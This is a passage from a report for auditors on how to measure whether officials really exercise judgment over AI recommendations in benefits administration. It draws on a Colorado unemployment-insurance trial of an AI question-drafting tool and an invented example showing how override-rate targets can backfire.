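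A trial can still detect this influence. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports one run with Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. When a claimant and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends them questions before deciding. The researchers built a tool that suggests topics and drafts the questions. Eight adjudicators worked on 200 old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. Each claim went to four of them, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. The software recorded how long they took and what they edited. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

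All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but on average it saved them only four seconds per draft, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewers did not find the drafts written with it better overall. The tool did change the adjudicators' behaviour slightly. When they sent questions, they asked an average of 4.3 with the tool and 3.8 without it. The effect was larger for two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers preferred the other adjudicators' drafts to those the two wrote without the tool, but showed no such preference when the two used it.

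For an auditor, this is evidence of influence that an override rate would not capture, and here the influence seems to have been good. It also shows why auditors should not rely on asking officials whether a tool helps. The trial is limited evidence about who decides, because it measured the questions and did not follow the claims to a new decision. It was also small, and the agency, which had to take adjudicators away from a backlog of real claims, chose the eight who took part.

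Agencies could run similar trials of general-purpose assistants by giving them to randomly chosen teams first. Auditors could then compare how often teams with and without the assistant refuse claims, what reasons they give and how many of their decisions are overturned on appeal. Such a trial must start before everyone has the assistant. After that, officials who had it taken away would be working in an unfamiliar way, and few may remember how they used to do the job.

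### Overriding for show

Officials who know that auditors count overrides may override more often. Suppose managers in the invented agency want the rate to rise from 2% to 10%. In the sample of 400 cases, officials would have to change another 32 recommendations. If they chose these at random, they would fix one or two more errors and reverse about 30 correct recommendations. The number of wrong decisions would rise from 20 to about 49, even though the agency's reported override rate would look better.

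The correction rate would rise too, from 25% to about 31%. Auditors therefore need to count the sound recommendations that officials wrongly overrode as well as the errors they corrected. The original sample had two of these wrong overrides, and there would be more than 30 after the change. An audit office should also avoid setting a target for overrides, since the right number depends on how often the system is wrong.

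People may also work more carefully while someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. This may have happened in the Colorado trial. Reviewers compared the questions that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial with those the agency had originally sent, and preferred the trial versions 56% of the time and the originals 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the trial itself may have made adjudicators take more care, although the participants may also have been unusually skilled or under less pressure than usual.

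An auditor can reduce this problem by sampling cases that officials decided before they knew about the audit, provided the agency kept the files and logs. This works best the first time, because once re-examination becomes routine, officials will know that auditors may check any decision, and some may read the files more carefully. That would make the measurements less typical of unaudited offices, but it would also mean that more claimants had an official actually consider their case.
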